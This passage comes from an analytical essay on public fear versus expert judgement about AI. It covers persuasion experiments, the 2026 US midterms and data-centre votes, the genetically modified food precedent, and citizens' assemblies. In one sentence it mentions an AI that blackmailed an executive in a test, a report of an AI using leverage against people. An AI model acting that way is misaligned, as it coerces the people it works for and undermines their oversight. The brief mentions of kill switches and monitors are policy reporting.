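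The newcomers' shift is hard to explain by chance. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the arguments changed their estimate, and all nine raised it. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, all nine would have gone up about once in 512 times. The experts' shift is much weaker evidence, because only two of them changed their estimate. Both lowered it, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

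It is less clear whether the newcomers learned something. They had just listened to a persuasive speaker and may have felt that they were expected to give a higher number. The comparison also leaves out people who left early, who may have been the least impressed. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds could easily have decided that they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

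Kestin and Soares point out that people, especially newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates, and take this as a sign of real changes in belief. It is, but it doesn't show that people understood the subject better. In the Rutgers survey, daily users of AI felt much surer than others that they understood it but scored almost the same on a test. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of those in the comparison already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The results can't show how the talk would affect people who would never have chosen to attend.

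Field tried something similar on AI experts, but assigned the arguments at random. In the 2025 survey, each expert read one of four short texts:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- a warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison

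The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. They became very slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and which text they read made little difference. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Field suggests that experts hold firm world views and may be defensive about them. Some of their objections were about the reasoning, though. One expert complained that projecting trends in the same way for computer chips would eventually give transistors smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics.

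The experiment was too small to show that arguments don't move experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual shifts varied by about one point on the five-point scale, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved people by less than half that much, and detecting the effect took thousands of participants.

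Field also found that experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers (a correlation of −0.23), and some experts may have learned about it because they were already worried.

### What this means for the deficit model

The Harvard audience became more afraid after hearing an hour of information, and readers of headlines became more or less worried depending on what the headlines were about. These results don't fit the deficit model, the view that people fear a technology because they know too little about it, so information should calm them. Learning that AI detects tumours and learning that it has blackmailed an executive in a test both add to a person's knowledge, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on fear.

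It is also unclear whether general knowledge of AI makes people more or less favourable towards it. In the two experiments on progress frames and trust, people with more AI competence judged AI more favourably. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* treats knowledge as something that can affect people's willingness to use AI products through both the risks they see and the good they expect AI to do for society. It measured literacy by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", so a confident person could score high without knowing much.

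The deficit model works for some narrow fears. Someone who worries that each question to a chatbot uses a huge amount of electricity has a factual belief that a figure can correct. The model works badly when people worry about consent or distrust the company that supplies the figure.

None of these experiments separates the effect of understanding an argument from that of hearing something frightening. A decisive one would divide a random sample of adults into five groups, each with a different text of the same length:

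1. a text about something other than AI
2. an explanation of how developers train and test AI models, with no verdict on the danger
3. the best argument that people could lose control of AI
4. the best argument that they won't
5. a frightening story about AI that explains nothing

Supporters and critics of each argument would have to agree on the wording beforehand. The researchers would ask about feelings, probabilities, priorities and policies separately, and would ask the probability question in both percentages and odds. They would also test whether people could explain what they had read in their own words. They would repeat all the questions six months later, because a change that disappears within a week matters little to politics.

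The deficit model would gain support if the neutral explanation improved understanding and reduced worry, and lose it if understanding improved but worry stayed the same or rose. If the argument and the story raised worry equally, and people who had understood the argument were no more worried than those who hadn't, the argument's persuasive power would come mostly from fear. Telling half of each group that the text came from a company, and the other half that it came from a university, would show how much the effects depend on trust in the source.

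Such an experiment is feasible. Each group needs about 1,570 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, if the standard deviation of answers is about one point. Five groups need 7,850 people, or about 11,200 at the start if 30% drop out before the last interview. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many. AI researchers would be harder to recruit. About 8% of those Field invited got past the reading. At that rate, even two groups of 1,570 would take some 39,000 invitations, though O'Donovan and colleagues sent more than twice as many for their survey.

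## What the gap does to votes, laws and the use of AI

People give four main reasons why the gap between public fear and expert judgement matters. They claim that the gap draws attention to the wrong harms, that public fear supplies the political support that experts' warnings lack, that fear delays useful AI, and that warnings that seem exaggerated damage experts' credibility. The American elections of 3 November 2026 are the best test so far of the claims about attention and political support. Genetically modified food offers a longer record for judging the claim about delay.

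### The votes on data centres

Voters in 10 states decided dozens of local measures on data centres that day. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 by the broadcaster CNBC. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47, including some general planning rules that do not mention data centres. On either count, supporters of restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

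In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote and overturned the decision by about 80%, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

The landslides are weaker evidence of national opinion than they seem. Only about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens, not officials. A town where nobody minds data centres is unlikely to hold such a vote. But national opinion was similar. In exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, and CBS found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed.

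### Whether attention goes to the wrong harms

The reasons voters gave may seem to support the claim that attention goes to the wrong harms. Lundry cites a TrueDot.ai poll of 1,952 registered voters in which 23% said higher electricity bills were their main worry about data centres. Harm from AI itself and strain on the grid were each the main worry for 15%, and water use for 13%. That order will seem strange to anyone who takes a 5% chance of extinction seriously. Mahoney also reports anger about air pollution.

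The voters were deciding about data centres, though, which do raise electricity bills in regions short of power. No local ballot measure was about whether AI systems would obey their makers.

Most of this opposition doesn't seem to be fear of AI. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres, they split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who saw a data centre mainly as a step towards dangerous AI should object to one a thousand miles away almost as much as to one next door.

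In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxiety about AI still affected how people saw data centres. Mills also describes focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Persily warned against dismissing the objections about bills and water as irrational.

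Attention to electricity bills would do damage only if it displaced attention to something worse, and that hasn't obviously happened in Congress. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate chip exports, military AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models before release. The evidence for displacement is weak so far, though it may look stronger in a year if Congress spends its time on electricity prices.

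### How much AI moved the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale called AI a "newly prominent issue" on which candidates of both parties had campaigned. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since candidates can campaign heavily on an issue that changes few votes.

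Other analysts disagreed more sharply. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on exit polls in which most voters called the subject a top issue, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The table shows why they could all find a poll to suit them. Its figures come from Lundry, Mills, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

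| Poll | What the figure counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrueDot.ai, direct question | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot.ai, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced my vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
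| TrueDot.ai | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is the country's most important problem | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove my vote | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena | AI or data centres were the most important issue (free choice of answer) | Under 0.5% |

The 57% and the 33% come from two random halves of the same sample. Pollsters asked one half how much data centres had influenced their vote. With the other half, they started by asking whether data centres had influenced their vote at all, which made it easy to answer "no". OpenAI paid for the poll and would presumably prefer the lower figure, but the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dispute.

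The NBC figure looks less impressive next to others in the same poll, where 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

A small group can still decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters choose a candidate on the issue of AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly. If two-thirds of them vote for the Democrat, the Democrat's margin improves by one point. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won a Senate seat by about five points, so a bloc of that size would not have changed the result.

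Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked instead at who lost. By the day after the election, its scorecard classed 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". But most incumbents who lose in a Democratic landslide are Republicans, and the scorecard also rates Republicans in Congress as far friendlier to data centres than Democrats. The useful comparison would be with Republicans who survived in equally close seats.

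AI probably helped the Democrats a little, mostly by giving them a visible example of high bills and corporate influence.

### Whether public fear gives expert warnings political force

Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so their spending shows what they believed would work. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies to account. It found only two ads mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using this message, and its count includes ads about tax breaks and political donations as well as AI. Few of the ads seem to have been about losing control of AI, though Hashim and colleagues describe one in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of extinction.

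The industry's campaign money achieved little. Leading the Future, which launched with more than $100 million to discourage regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It then lost in South Carolina, the only competitive general-election race it had entered. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that most Republicans backed by such groups lost, but many Republicans without their backing also lost.

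Some Republican officials changed their position that autumn. On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in early October the White House announced a task force on AI, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters).

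The shift was limited. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Electoral pressure is a plausible reason for the softer tone, but company leaders had called for a slowdown in the same weeks and AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising, so the timing can't show which of these factors mattered.

There is also evidence that experts can influence lawmakers without help from voters. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that senators of both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation and warning. That report appeared two days after his announcement. A month later, Hashim and Irwin wrote that a deal on the bill was a long way off. The warning seems to have prompted work on a bill but not secured the votes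 to pass it.

The election supplied some of those votes. WilmerHale gives the Democrats 55 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so five Republicans would have to join them. Trump would also have to sign the bill. Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring tests of the most powerful models.

Politicians' proposals after the election are better evidence for the claim than the ads are. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revised a bill to cover catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. These proposals address the worries of AI safety researchers, while most voters were thinking about prices. Public anger seems to have made it safer for politicians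 to act on experts' warnings, even where the public and the experts feared different things.

That support may not last. A law that makes data centres pay for their own power lines could satisfy a voter whose main complaint is the electricity bill, and that voter would then have no further reason to press for safety tests.

### Whether fear slows useful adoption

Many Americans worry about AI and use it anyway, as the Rutgers survey showed.

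Voters can slow AI down in a way that individual users don't. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Technology shares fell after the election on fears of slower building, the same source reports.

The 45% covers only planned additions to data centres, and companies can build some of that capacity in other states or abroad. Nobody has measured how many useful applications the delay would prevent, and it would slow fraud and fake videos as well as medical research. People who want frontier AI to advance more slowly would see the delay as a benefit. Fear is likely to delay construction, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it deprives people of useful AI.

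### The precedent of genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered directly. In surveys that Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of American scientists but 37% of the public considered it safe to eat. This 51-point gap was the widest on any subject Pew asked about, including climate change.

One of the first GM products sold well. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, which cost less than ordinary paste. But in March of that year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. After that, people had little trust in official promises about food. By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands, and the paste was no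 longer sold.

The European Union approved no new GM products between 1998 and 2004. When approvals resumed, it required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM material in any ingredient, and European food companies mostly avoided ingredients that would need a label. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delays had broken trade rules, but the ruling didn't change shoppers' opinions. Since 2015 countries in the union have been able to ban the growing of GM crops on their territory, and more than half have.

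American regulators treated most GM foods much like other foods, and more than 90% of the country's maize and soya is now genetically modified. In Europe, public fear did more to keep GM food off the shelves than out of the food chain. Europe imports large quantities of GM soya to feed farm animals, and meat from those animals does not have to be labelled as GM-fed.

Genetically modified (GM) food is a discouraging precedent for anyone worried that public fear will hold back useful applications of AI. Europe had largely excluded GM foods for over fifteen years by 2016, when the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that they were less safe than other foods.

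The comparison between GM food and AI fails on the most important point, because scientists mostly told the public that GM food was safe, while many AI experts are themselves alarmed. The heads of the leading AI companies have also asked for a slowdown. Since there is no scientific consensus that AI is safe, Americans who tell pollsters that it is developing too fast are not rejecting one.

Shoppers also saw little benefit from GM crops, which mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. They could easily buy something else. Chatbots are useful to the people who use them, which makes a consumer boycott less likely. But a label can't help someone whose employer or bank has already adopted AI.

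### Whether exaggerated warnings cost experts their credibility

Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence for this claim. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, presumably because some residents had stopped taking shelter.

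People can check a tornado warning within the hour, but a warning about the end of the decade takes years to check. If the forecast was a 10% chance of the world ending, survival would hardly be a reason to trust the forecaster less. Many people, though, will remember only that somebody predicted the end of the world and it didn't happen.

So far the public seems to believe the warnings. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Individual experts have also kept their credibility after bad predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, but ten years later the BBC was asking Hinton about the chance of human extinction.

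The 60% figure dates from September 2026, when the warnings were new, so it can't show what repeated false alarms would do. Experts also risk their credibility when they reassure people wrongly, as British officials did over beef. A researcher who privately gives a 10% chance of disaster but publicly says there is nothing to worry about would lose far more trust if the disaster came. Experts can better protect their credibility by giving the probability, the time limit and the reason together, so that people can later see what they claimed.

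### Educate the public, defer to experts or share the decision

Giving the public better information, as some people recommend, works for narrow factual errors, but the focus groups that Mills describes show that it may do little to persuade people that more data centres are needed. When participants learned that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more should be built.

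Information may reduce opposition to a technology more when it gives people some control. Vermont made labels on GM food compulsory in 2016. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk later found that opposition to GM food had fallen by 19% there relative to the rest of the country. The labels let people avoid GM food but included no argument that it was safe.

Others would leave the decisions to experts. This makes sense for questions such as whether a safety test measures what its designers think it measures. It is less helpful on the overall danger, because the estimates of ordinary AI researchers and specialists in existential risk differ fivefold. A machine-learning researcher also has no special authority on whether a town should accept higher bills so that a company can train a larger model. In the TrueDot.ai poll, 28% of voters said their vote had been affected by politicians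 not listening, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Telling these voters to defer to experts would probably make them angrier.

The third position is that lay people should have a formal say through citizens' assemblies. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members then question experts, discuss the subject and make recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls for such discussions to become part of international AI governance.

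In March 2024 Taiwan held a citizens' assembly on one harm from AI, criminals' use of deepfakes of famous people to advertise fraudulent investments. Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, for *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who reflected the population. They met online in groups of about ten, with experts available to answer questions. They favoured making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding platforms responsible for losses if they fail to. In July the legislature passed a fraud law that did both.

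The government was already working against online fraud, so the assembly may have supported a law that was coming anyway. Fraud is also easy to agree on, because almost everyone opposes it. People would disagree much more about the pace of frontier AI, and assembly members would depend heavily on whichever experts the organisers invited.

California used a more open design, inviting every resident in May 2026 to take part in an online programme on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Because people chose to join, the results may mostly reflect the views of people with strong opinions or spare time. Selecting participants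 by lot reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people can still decline.

Citizens' assemblies are best suited to questions about consent and who should bear the burdens, on which experts have no special claim to be right. They are less suited to estimating the chance of catastrophe, which a few weekends of discussion can't teach anyone to do. A global assembly couldn't make a company or government obey it, and it might come too late. Taiwan's assembly took about four months to lead to a law, while some people in AI policy think that AI could be training its own successors by the summer of 2027.
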